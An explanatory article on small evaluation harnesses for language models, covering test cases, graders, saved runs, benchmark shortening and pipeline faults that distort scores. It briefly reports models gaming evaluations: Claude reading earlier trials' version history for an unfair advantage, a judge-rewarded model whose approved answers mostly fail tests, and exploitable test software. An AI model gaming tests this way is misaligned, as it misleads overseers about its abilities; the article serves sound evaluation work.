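# Small automated test harnesses for language models, and why people still probe by hand

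## What is a minimal evaluation harness?

An evaluation harness is a program that gives a language model a fixed set of test inputs, grades the results and records them. Developers use one to find out what a change has broken, just as programmers use automated tests for ordinary software. The change may be a new version of the model, an edited instruction or an extra tool, and developers can rarely predict from inspecting it how the model's behaviour will shift. Language models also answer the same input differently each time, so a quick try by hand is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Harnesses range from public frameworks that run hundreds of academic tests to scripts of a few dozen lines that one person wrote for one product. Developers also probe models by hand, talking to the model and reading what it does, which tends to catch different failures from those a harness catches.

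*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an evaluation as a process that gives a system tasks, checks its answers or actions, and produces a score. The smallest useful harness also saves the raw outputs and compares the new results with an earlier run.

### The terms, on an invented example

Suppose an online shop's support assistant is a language model with two tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. `look_up_order` returns an order's contents, price and delivery date, and `issue_refund` sends the customer's money back. The shop refunds any order in full up to 30 days after delivery and gives no refunds after that.

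A **test case** is one input with a stated criterion of success, and a **suite** is a set of test cases that run together. A **trial** is one attempt by the assistant at one test case. The **grader** decides whether the trial succeeded. It can be a rule, a program, a person, or a second language model (called a **model judge**). The **transcript** is the full record of the trial, including every message, every tool call and any visible reasoning.

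The **final state** is the condition of the environment when the trial ends, which for the shop means its table of refunds. It can contradict the transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The shop's assistant could promise a refund and never issue it, or write a flawless message and issue the refund twice.

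The **agent scaffold** is the software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. It passes the customer's message to the model, carries out the model's tool calls, returns the results and stops when the model has finished. Customers use the scaffold every day. The evaluation harness wraps around it and is used only for testing, so any score measures the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which some writers shorten to "harness", so in other sources that word can mean either program.

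Here are three test cases for the invented shop, with the test data that they rely on:

```
Test shop, date fixed at 20 March
  order 1042: lamp,    25.00, due 23 March
  order 1077: kettle,  40.00, delivered 15 March
  order 1019: desk,   180.00, delivered 4 January

id:      status-01
message: "Where is order 1042?"
pass if: answer contains "23 March" or "March 23"
         and the refund table is empty

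id:      refund-in-time-01
message: "The kettle from order 1077 came cracked. I want my money back."
pass if: the refund table holds exactly one refund,
         for order 1077, of 40.00

id:      refund-too-late-01
message: "I've changed my mind about order 1019. Please refund it."
pass if: the refund table is empty
         and answer contains "30 days" or "30-day"
```

The date is fixed so that the desk is 75 days past delivery on every run. All three prices differ, so a wrong amount in the refund table can be traced to its order. Test cases can include far more than this. Anthropic's example of a refund case uses a model judge to check for empathy, caps the refund at 100 and allows at most ten turns, though the guide says it includes so many graders to show the range.

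### The loop

The whole harness fits in some twenty lines of pseudocode:

```
# RUN: the only part that calls the assistant
for case in read("cases.jsonl"):
    for n in 1..3:
        shop = fresh_copy("test_shop.db")
        transcript = run_assistant(case.message, shop, settings)
        append("runs/new.jsonl", case.id, n, settings,
               transcript, final_state(shop))

# GRADE: works from the saved trials
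for trial in read("runs/new.jsonl"):
    case = lookup("cases.jsonl", trial.case_id)
    failed = [c for c in case.checks if not c.holds(trial)]
    append("grades/new.jsonl", trial.case_id, trial.n, failed)

# COMPARE: with the last run that a person accepted
for case in read("cases.jsonl"):
    old = count_passes("grades/accepted.jsonl", case.id)
    new = count_passes("grades/new.jsonl", case.id)
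    if new != old:
        print(case.id, old, "->", new)

# A person reads the differences and decides whether
# the new run becomes the accepted one.
```

The test cases sit in a plain text file, one per line. The harness runs three trials of each case, each with a fresh copy of the test shop. Otherwise, the second trial of the kettle case would start with the order already refunded. Leftover data can also inflate a model's score. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier trials.

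`run_assistant` should be the same scaffold that customers use, pointed at test data. *Building an eval harness for model selection and regression monitoring* (Butts, 2026) describes this approach for a chatbot that answers questions about the punctuality and dropped trips of AC Transit, a Californian bus operator. The harness runs the production code and replaces only the live database with invented figures. These are deliberately distinct, so if the test data give Route 1T a total of 180 dropped trips and the answer contains 180, the model very probably read the tool's result rather than making up a plausible number. The suite has 16 scenarios totalling 18 conversation turns, uses no model judge, and writes detailed results and a short summary to files. Butts starts it by hand when a decision requires it, because every run costs money.

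The last step compares results one test case at a time, so a developer who sees `refund-too-late-01 3 -> 0` knows which transcripts to open. A fall from 3 to 2 may be chance, and there are too few trials to tell.

### Why running and grading stay apart

Saving the answers takes more code than grading each one as it arrives and keeping only the score, but it lets the developer regrade them if the grader is wrong, as first versions often are. Suppose the assistant answers the question about the lamp with "It should reach you on Monday the 23rd", which is correct, but the check fails it. The developer can correct the check and regrade the saved answers in seconds, without calling the assistant again. Because the answers haven't changed, any change in the score comes from the grader. If the developer had rerun everything, both the answers and the rule would have changed, and nobody could have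 separated their effects on the score. The accepted run also needs regrading under the new rule, or the comparison will mix the same two effects.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how much grading stored answers a second time can reveal. The study held 128 answers to each of 421 coding problems, from a version of the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that had been trained with rewards for a model judge's approval. A model judge accepted at least one answer on 96.44% of the problems, but at least one answer passed the tests on only 28.27%. The test figure is probably too low, because many of the problems didn't specify the function name the tests would call. Checking only whether Python can parse the code avoids this problem, and 66.90% of the individual answers failed that check. In an earlier batch, from what should have been the same model, 0.42% failed.

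Fetanat could not find out what had gone badly wrong between the two batches, because the records of the original model files and the software that served them were incomplete. Fetanat advises storing four things with every run: the model's answers, what the judge read and decided, the settings that produced the answers, and a checksum of each model file (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does). Someone who uses a model through a company's servers has no files to fingerprint, so they should record the exact model name and the date in the `settings` that the loop above saves with every trial.

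### Three real designs

In February 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini published a personal suite of nearly 100 tests, drawn from Carlini's own past conversations with language models. By the standards of 2026 the questions are easy, but the form has aged well. As Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, explains, each test is a chain of steps joined by a sign that means "and then do". The simplest reads:

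```
"Write hello world in python" >> LLMRun() >> PythonRun() >> SubstringEvaluator("hello world")
```

The harness sends the request to the model, runs the returned code in a container (a sealed-off environment on the same machine) and looks for the expected words in the output. In a longer chain, the model has to write a C program that draws an American flag. The harness runs the program, shows the picture to a model that can read images and checks that the description names the United States. Another chain lets the model issue up to four commands in a row to set up a code repository. The tests are written in ordinary Python, with a new meaning that Carlini gave to the `>>` operator, as Willison points out in *yet-another-applied-llm-benchmark*. Carlini described the result as "a benchmark for me" and did not claim to measure general ability. A new test takes a line or two, so a failure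 met at work can be in the suite within minutes.

The programmer Simon Willison released smevals in July 2026 with the applied AI lab Prime Radiant, after two earlier attempts at such a tool. A suite is a directory of settings files. One command runs it against any number of models and a second grades the stored runs, which keeps the two steps separate, as described above. Other commands display the results in a browser or turn them into a static web page. *smevals* (Willison, 2026) gives an example suite that asks models for haiku and checks only that the reply has exactly three non-empty lines. A check can also be a custom script or a question put to another model. Each suite tests "configs". A config is a model together with, for instance, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's message) and its scaffold, so the same suite can compare two prompts as easily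 as two models.

EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* applies the same idea at a much larger scale. It contains more than 60 academic benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks and variants, works with models on the user's own hardware or behind commercial interfaces, and supplies the scores for a well-known public leaderboard. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describes it as an "orchestration" library, meant to run any benchmark on any model reproducibly, not to decide which benchmarks matter. Much of the library exists to make results reproducible, because hundreds of research papers rely on it and their numbers are comparable only if everyone asks the questions in the same way.

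EleutherAI's framework still follows the same loop. It has an option to save the model's outputs for later grading, and EleutherAI advises users of commercial chat models to look through about ten sample outputs before trusting the scores. The vocabulary varies more between harnesses. A "task" is a single test case in smevals but usually a whole benchmark in EleutherAI's framework. Willison found that settling the vocabulary took more time than any other part of the project.

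The large framework could rank models on school science, which the invented shop doesn't need, but it has no test of the 30-day rule.

### What the small version leaves out

The pseudocode sends only one message, but real customers reply, change their minds and refer back to what they wrote earlier. Butts keeps the earlier turns in the conversation and grades each turn separately, so that a bad follow-up is caught even when the first answer was good. When the customer's next message depends on what the assistant did, developers often have a second language model play the customer.

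The loop also runs its trials one at a time. If each trial takes 20 seconds, 30 test cases with three trials each take half an hour, which is bearable. A thousand test cases would take nearly 17 hours. At that scale, the harness needs to run trials in parallel, retry when the model's server fails, and avoid counting those failures as wrong answers.

More capable agents are harder to evaluate. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes a test case in a current agent benchmark as a container with a whole software project inside. The model makes tens or hundreds of tool calls, and the grading may need its own container. Starting each trial with a fresh copy of one small database no longer guarantees that trials won't affect each other. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists problems that audits keep finding in widely used agent benchmarks, including graders that reject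 valid work, test software that a model can exploit for a better score, and missing statistical tests. The shop can put off dealing with most of these problems while its assistant has two tools and the developers only want to catch large breakages. The twenty-line harness is no longer enough once the assistant can run code or browse the web, or a purchase depends on a difference of a few percentage points.

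### Regression tests and capability tests

A **regression test** is a test case that the system already passes, kept to show when a change breaks it. A **capability test** is one that the system often fails, kept to measure improvement. The group depends on how often the system passes the test, so the same test can move from one group to the other. Anthropic recommends a pass rate near 100% for regression tests and a low starting rate for capability tests, which "graduate" into regression tests once the system passes them reliably.

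If the shop's assistant passes the three test cases above almost every time, they are regression tests, and any clear drop in the pass rate is worth investigating. In another test case, a customer asks in one message for refunds on the kettle and the desk, and the assistant should refund the kettle but not the desk. If it manages this in only three trials out of ten, the test case measures capability, and a single failure is unsurprising.

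A combined score for the two groups doesn't show whether the assistant has lost an old ability or gained a new one. Suppose the suite has 27 regression tests, all passing, and 3 capability tests, all failing, for a score of 90%. If a change makes the assistant pass one of the hard cases but fail an easy one, the score is still 90%, even though the shop may now be refusing refunds it owes. Butts also reports a separate pass rate for behaviour that must not break, such as staying on topic and resisting instructions that a user hides in a question, so a formatting error can't count as much as one of these failures in the decision to deploy.

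### Known expectations and unknown failures

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) frames such a test as the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Someone must supply both the input and an idea of the right thing before the harness can run, and a person looking for an unknown failure lacks at least one of them. Husain (2026) describes a case of this in *Claude's new auto eval tool*. Husain and a colleague tried the tool, which helps developers build evaluations, on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. It listed likely failures and asked them to choose before they had reviewed the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the failure it recommended ever happened.

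The shop's suite has a gap of this kind. An assistant that refunds order 1077 to anyone who types its number would pass all three test cases, because no criterion covers who is asking and the test shop contains orders but no customers. Anthropic's illustrative refund case does require an identity check. The shop's developers could add one in a few minutes, and the harness would then apply it on every run, but someone first has to notice that it is missing.

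## Which test cases belong in a small suite?

By the time a team builds a harness, it usually knows of more failures than it could quickly make up. Developers have questions they try before every release, and users have filed bug reports and sent complaints to support. Anthropic recommends drawing the first test cases from these sources, starting with the failures that affect users most. Test cases can also come from real transcripts, as Carlini's did.

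Anthropic's January 2026 guide suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures as a first suite. A few dozen cases are enough early in development because each change to the system tends to have a large effect. Changes to a mature agent have smaller effects, which take a larger and harder suite to detect. Many teams put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds of cases, but waiting makes the cases harder to write. Product requirements translate almost directly into test cases at the start, while a team that waits has to work out the requirements from a live system.

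Reported failures are a skewed sample. Customers complain when the shop's assistant refuses a refund they are owed, but they rarely report one it wrongly granted on day 45. Someone has to look for those mistakes in the transcripts or the refund table.

### What makes a test case sound

Two experts in the field should independently agree on whether a trial passed. Suppose a parcel from the invented shop arrived at six in the evening exactly 30 days ago, and the customer asks for a refund at nine tonight. One engineer counts days and expects a refund, while another counts hours and expects a refusal. The policy allows both readings, so the shop has to choose one before anyone can write the case, and that choice is useful in itself.

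Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution for each case, meaning a known correct result that passes every grader. For the cracked kettle case, a developer would enter a refund of 40.00 for order 1077 by hand and run the grader on the result. If the result fails, the fault is in the case. When a capable model fails a case in every one of many trials, the case is also more often broken than too hard.

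The instructions should make clear everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found a violation of this rule. If the instructions don't specify where to save a script, but the tests check only one file path, an agent can write a perfect script and still fail. METR, an evaluation organisation, found a related fault in its own benchmark. In some tasks, the instruction was to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

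The shop's `refund-too-late-01` could have the same fault. It passes only if the answer contains "30 days" or "30-day", yet the customer never asks for a reason. The case is fair if the assistant's system prompt requires it to state the 30-day limit whenever it refuses a refund. Otherwise, the developers should add that instruction or drop the check.

### Testing both sides of a rule

If a suite tests only cases where a behaviour should occur, a model can pass by doing it every time. Anthropic's engineers faced this problem when they built tests for web search in Claude.ai. They wrote queries for which the model should search, such as one about the weather, and queries it should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

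The shop's first three test cases lean towards refusal, since only one of them calls for a refund. An assistant that answers delivery questions correctly and turns down every refund by quoting the 30-day rule would pass two out of three. Pairs of cases that differ in a single respect correct this:

| The assistant should issue a refund | The assistant should not issue a refund |
|---|---|
| The order arrived 30 days ago | The order arrived 31 days ago |
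| "The kettle came cracked. I want my money back." | "The kettle came cracked. I don't want my money back, just a new lid." |
| The buyer asks about order 1077 | Somebody else asks about order 1077 |
| Nobody has refunded order 1077 yet | The shop refunded order 1077 yesterday |

The last two pairs need customers and past refunds in the test data. If the suite includes both halves of a pair, a change that makes the assistant uniformly stricter or more generous will make one of them fail.

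### Three types of test from CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a systematic way to think of test cases, adapted from software testing. At the time, a typical language model did one job, such as deciding whether a tweet was positive or negative. CheckList starts with a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as coping with negation, names or typing errors, and its columns are three types of test.

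A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple examples, with known answers, that target one behaviour. Templates make the examples easy to produce. Filling in "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" from word lists gives every combination, such as "I didn't love the food".

An **invariance test** changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change the predicted sentiment, but in three commercial systems it did in 7% to 21% of cases.

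A **directional expectation test** changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the system rate it as more positive.

Here is one of each for the invented shop:

```
id:      refund-simple-01      (minimum functionality)
message: "Please refund order 1077."
pass if: the refund table holds exactly one refund,
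         for order 1077, of 40.00

id:      refund-same-01        (invariance)
first:   "The kettle from order 1077 came cracked.
          I want my money back."
second:  "hi, kettel from order 1077 came cracked,
          i want my money back"
pass if: the refund table is the same after both

id:      refund-later-01       (directional expectation)
message: "Please refund order 1077."
first:   kettle delivered 15 March
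second:  kettle delivered 4 January
pass if: the second run refunds less than the first
```

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so nobody has to know the correct output for either input. This helps with questions that have no single right answer, but an assistant that wrongly refuses both messages still passes `refund-same-01`, so the shop needs the minimum functionality test as well. With today's models, the two refund tables may also differ by chance, so several trials of each message are safer than one.

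Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the grid helps people. Practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team that had already tested its commercial sentiment model extensively found new bugs too. The models in these studies are long out of date, but the benefit doesn't depend on the model, because it came from prompting people to consider cases they would have skipped.

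### Which changes of wording matter

Typing errors are the easiest variation to generate, but they tend to disrupt models less than natural rewording does. FLUKE, a framework from Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), makes one small, controlled change at a time to existing test items. GPT-4o wrote the changed versions, and people checked that each was still solvable and whether its correct answer had changed. The study covered six tasks, with around 100 changed items for each type of change.

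The measure was the percentage of items on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are averages over five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1) on two of the tasks:

| Change | School maths problems | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Punctuation | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| Active to passive voice | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Casual style | 4.0% | 11.0% |
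| Singaporean English | 3.0% | 12.8% |
| Negation | 12.8% | 23.2% |

Each test has about 100 items, so 1% is a single item, and inconsistent answers raise the figure even when the wording stays the same. The smallest differences therefore mean little. Negation has a much larger effect, which appears in all five models. GPT-5 was the steadiest on the maths problems, at 7% for negation. Telling it what kind of change to expect did not consistently help.

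The pattern also depends on the task. When a model had to pick out the names of people, places and organisations, swapping in names from less familiar regions altered 26% of the results, often for the better, while negation altered about 7%. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume which variations matter for a new task.

These models are at least a year old, so the percentages are probably too high for current ones. The ordering is still a sensible guide to which kinds of rewording a small suite should prioritize. For the shop, "I don't want my money back, just a new lid" is a more useful test than another misspelling of "kettle".

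### Cutting a large benchmark down

A team might instead start from a large public benchmark and keep the best questions. In a well-known example, *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions, to 100 questions and estimated models' full scores to within about 2 percentage points on average.

The method needs the answers that many earlier models gave to every question. It then fits a model from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams such as the SAT:

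```
P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a·θ - b)))

θ: the abilities of the language model
a: the abilities the question calls on, and how strongly
b: the difficulty of the question
```

Questions with similar values of `a` and `b` go into the same group. The method makes 100 groups, keeps the question nearest the centre of each, and weights it by its group's share of all the questions. A question that stands for 280 of the 14,000 counts for 2% of the estimate. A new model answers only the 100 questions, and the weighted average of its results approximates its full score. The fitted formula can refine the estimate by predicting the model's results on the questions left out.

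The estimate relies on the same questions being hard for new models as for old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, using 11 methods on 19 benchmarks with 50 questions per new model. When the new models resembled the old ones, the better tinyBenchmarks method was off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 4.8 for a plain random sample. They then chose the questions using the weaker half of the models and tested the strongest 30%, which is closer to what happens when a better model comes out. The tinyBenchmarks error rose to 4.7 points, about the same as the random sample's 4.6. The error of the method that had done best in the first test rose from 2.7 to 12.8 points. Only one method still beat the random sample on average, with an error of 4.0 points. It corrects the result from a random sample with predictions based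 on the older models.

Ranking models with similar scores is even harder. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, found that no method of choosing ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, could correctly rank two models less than 3.5 points apart at least 80% of the time. Ranking models about 2 points apart often took 250 questions, and with that many, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the more sophisticated methods.

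Later work has tried to avoid depending on older models. *Scales++* (2025) picks questions by the mental demands they make. Using 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, it estimates scores to within 2.9 points. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions. For 27 newly released models, a few of each model's own scores improved the predictions more than extra data on older models did.

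*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that agents had solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks but largely preserved the ranking of agents on seven benchmarks, even for new agents and unfamiliar scaffolds. Score predictions became much less accurate.

### Why the shortened version loses rare failures

Ranking models and catching breakages require different questions. A task that every model passes doesn't help rank them, so these methods include few or none of those tasks. Ndzomga's filter drops them all. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shortened six safety benchmarks by first discarding prompts on which the tested models behaved almost identically, then choosing among the rest. Either rule would remove most of the shop's regression tests, because the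 assistant already passes them.

A small suite chosen to estimate an average score can also miss failures that affect only a few cases. In a hypothetical suite of 1,000 cases, five check that the assistant never reveals one customer's order to another. If a new version fails all five, its score falls by half a percentage point. A shortened suite could omit all five and still estimate the full suite's score to within 2 points, as promised. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) points out that a subset with too many cases for one capability and too few for another can estimate the overall score almost perfectly while misjudging both capabilities, because the errors cancel out.

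Quotas help with categories that somebody has already named. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, has a short version with 80 of its 350 tasks, ten from each of eight language groups, spread over four levels of difficulty. Nobody can set a quota for a rare failure that hasn't been named, so a small suite can miss it. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), which proposes a method for shortening benchmarks, warns that heavy pruning may omit rare but important capabilities.

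Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026), in *MemRiskBench*, measured some of this loss on 120 scripted episodes that test an assistant's memory, including whether it shows one user's information to another. They ran five small models and then compared ways of choosing 24 episodes to keep. A random selection identified 60% of the "high-risk" models on average, and a selection balanced by type of failure identified only about 35%. Their own selection, which favours episodes that separate the models, identified all of them but covered under a third of the failures in the full set. "High-risk" meant the two models with the lowest pass rates, so this is better evidence that a short suite can miss a weak model than that it can miss a rare, severe failure in a strong one.

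A small product suite seldom needs shortening anyway, because even 50 cases would take under an hour at the pace assumed earlier.

### When a test case wears out

A suite is saturated when the system passes every test in it that can be passed. A saturated suite can still catch regressions but can't measure improvement. Anthropic cites the code-review company Qodo, which at first saw little gain from Claude Opus 4.5 because its coding tests allowed only one attempt at short tasks. The model had improved on longer, more complex work, so Qodo built a new set of agent tests to measure that improvement.

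When scores are close to the maximum, the number of failures is more informative than the score. On one of the safety benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed, which has 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. A score of 0.957 there means 43 unsafe replies and a score of 0.999 means one, a difference that is easy to miss from the scores alone.

Cases can also leak into a model's training data, and a model that has memorised the answer may pass without having the ability being tested. On the maths problems in FLUKE, which come from a public benchmark released in 2021, models often ignored a negation that changed the answer. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. That may be part of the explanation, but negation caused even more trouble in the instruction-following task, where there is no single answer to memorise, so the models may also handle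 negation badly. A more direct check for memorisation is to change the numbers in a case so that the right answer changes, and see whether the model still gives the old one. The shop can keep its cases off the public web and occasionally change its invented prices.

A long run of passes is a poor reason to delete a regression test, because the test is there to catch later breakage. If the suite becomes too slow, the team can run the oldest cases less often and run all of them when it changes the model. Ndzomga similarly recommends using a short version of public benchmarks routinely and running the full version after any large jump in capability.

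Cases need editing or retiring when the product changes. If the shop extended its refund period to 60 days, the order delivered 31 days ago would move to the other column of the table. Day 75 would still be too late to refund the desk, but `refund-too-late-01` would fail an assistant that correctly said "60 days".

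## How can a score change when the model has not?

A score is the result of a series of steps, and the model carries out only one of them. If the score changes when the model has not, the cause is in another step. A fault in any of those other steps can lower a good model's score or raise a bad one's.

Consider one trial of the invented shop's `refund-too-late-01`, in which a customer asks for a refund on a desk 75 days after delivery:

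1. The harness reads the test case and makes a fresh copy of the test shop.
2. The scaffold puts the customer's message into a template with the system prompt and the descriptions of the two tools.
3. The scaffold sends the result to the model's server, with settings such as the maximum length of the reply.
4. The model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) until it finishes or something stops it.
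5. The scaffold carries out any tool calls and returns to step 3 with the results.
6. Once the model has finished, the harness picks out what the grader needs, here the reply and the refund table.
7. The grader checks them, and the harness adds the verdict to the score.

Suppose the server is overloaded at step 4 and returns nothing. If the harness saves this as an empty reply, the test fails because the words "30 days" are missing, even though the assistant never answered. If the developers had dropped the check for those words, the empty reply would pass, because the refund table is empty.

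Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the chain as nested functions:

```
score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D: the dataset of test cases
P: the prompt built from each test case
I: inference, in which the model m produces text
E: extraction of the answer from the text, and its scoring
A: aggregation of the results into one number
```

An audit of every step of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions and ten models, found 15 kinds of fault. A single one could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

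### What the prompt leaves out

CyberMetric, one of the audited benchmarks, shows models the answer format with a placeholder where the answer should go. Four of the ten models mishandled it. Two returned mostly empty replies, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers once the auditors removed the placeholder.

In another benchmark, SecEval, the general instructions call for "the correct answers", but some questions are worded as if only one answer is correct. The eight models with readable output gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of the 927 questions that have several correct answers. They received no credit for those responses, even when the letter was one of the correct answers.

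A vague prompt can also reverse a comparison. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, gave models 50 real product and policy changes and asked which of five outcomes, such as "ship" or "delay", had followed. With the original prompt, which didn't define the five labels, a small open model that the team had trained scored 62%, ahead of three larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 (46%), Claude Opus 4.8 (44%) and GPT-5.2 (38%). When the prompt defined the labels and discouraged hedging, the small model rose to 78%, but Claude Sonnet 5 rose to 80% and took the lead. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 68% and GPT-5.2 to 66%.

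A model's score can change when only the order of the worked examples in the prompt changes. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, each preceded by the same five examples. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orders of those examples.

Wording often matters much less than this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, varied the prompt and the randomness setting for the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be chance with so few questions. The effects in Augur and SecEval were large because the prompts did not make clear what the grader required. Developers can usually spot this fault by printing and reading one complete prompt, exactly as the server receives it.

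### Replies that stop too early

Every harness limits the length of a reply, often by keeping a default. Verma measured the effect of this limit on Qwen3-8B, using the 1,319 school maths questions in the GSM8K test set. The model always chose its most probable next token, and the prompts and scoring stayed the same.

| Limit in tokens | Correct answers | Replies that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
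| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The model writes out its working before the answer, so a low token limit cuts off the reply before the answer appears. With a limit of eight tokens, the model got one question right.

The last column is the **truncation rate**, the share of replies that stopped at the limit. It is the quickest way to find this fault, and the harness can calculate it if it saves why each reply ended. A high rate is a warning, but it doesn't show how many answers were lost. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the replies finished but 51.55% were correct, so at least a tenth of the replies reached the limit and were still marked correct.

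Verma recommends taking a sample of questions and raising the token limit until almost no replies are cut off and the score stops rising. Setting the limit too high adds few tokens on average, because the model usually stops by itself. In a second series of runs, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average reply from 290 tokens to 293. Seven final answers changed, but none went from wrong to right.

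Models that reason at length before answering need a higher token limit. Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, because it used all 256 on reasoning and never reached its answer.

Other settings can cut a reply short in the same way. A stop sequence is a string that ends the reply as soon as the model writes it. The benchmark RedSage-Bench uses a line break, and the model Qwen3.6 wrote one in its opening reasoning, so its reply ended before it gave an answer. Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and stripped the reasoning out before extracting the answer. The score rose by 85.9 points. SecEval allows five tokens per reply, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the harness found a few matching letters in the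 error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

The company that runs the model can also affect its score. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different providers and found that scores differed for every model. Some providers refused requests that came too fast, some returned empty or incomplete replies, and some applied a lower length limit than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, which it doesn't do for its published scores. A harness that counts errors this way measures the provider's reliability along with the model's ability.

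A server that works properly can still change the text of a model's replies. Verma ran 256 of the maths questions through Qwen3-8B with two versions of the code for one part of the model's calculation. Compared word for word, the replies differed on 55% of the questions, but on under 1% when the same version ran twice. The scores were 90.2% and 92.6%, too close on one small sample to show that either version is better.

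### Finding the answer in the reply

Many benchmarks need one number or letter from a long reply, so the harness applies a rule to extract it. Verma saved one set of replies to the maths questions, with a limit of 512 tokens, and scored it with three rules:

| Extraction rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 90.37% |
| Take the number after the marker `####` | 87.87% |
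| Look for phrases such as "answer is", or an equals sign near the end | 54.59% |

The replies were identical, so the rules caused the whole gap of nearly 36 points. The marker rule missed answers that the model put elsewhere. The phrase rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The last-number rule did best on these replies but would do badly for the invented shop, where the assistant might write "I've refunded 40.00 for order 1077".

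The first thing to check is how many replies the scoring rule cannot extract an answer from. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a rule that could read only 44% of one small model's replies to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the software marked the other 56% wrong. The study proposes that such a rule should read at least 95% of replies. That threshold would not expose a rule that extracts the wrong number, as Verma's phrase rule did, so someone also needs to compare a sample of extracted answers with the full replies.

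Leaving unreadable replies out of the total can be even more misleading. On one task in the audit, the model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. Its score was 100% by the benchmark's own method, but 0.2% if all 1,000 questions are counted. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with a standard prompt and extraction method, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%, so neither earlier score reflected its ability.

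The choice of extraction rule changed the scores of eight of the ten models in the audit. The largest gap was 79.7 points, but the median was 1.3. An error of one or two points is harder to notice than one of 80 because it looks like an ordinary difference between models.

The shop avoids most of this trouble because its refund table stores the amount as a number in a fixed column. Its grader can still give the wrong verdict on correctly extracted data.

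### Two ways to score a multiple-choice question

A harness can let the model write its answer and then extract the letter. It can also skip the writing and compare the probabilities that the model gives to each letter as the next token:

```
answer = the letter among A, B, C, D with the highest P(letter | prompt)
```

The second method needs no extraction rule, but it works only if the letter really is what comes next. Verma compared four set-ups on the same 1,000 MMLU questions, with a model recorded as Qwen3-14B:

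| Method | Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Chat template, no examples | 77.20% |
| Written answer | Chat template, five examples | 75.20% |
| Probabilities | Plain text, five examples | 75.80% |
| Probabilities at the first position | Chat template | 21.10% |

A chat template wraps the question in markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. A reply in a chat may open with a word such as "The" instead of the answer letter, and the letters' probabilities at that position are then a poor guide to which answer the model would choose. Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 21.10% from a model that otherwise scores above 75% suggests a problem with the scoring method. A developer can check this by letting the model answer a few questions freely and seeing where the letter appears.

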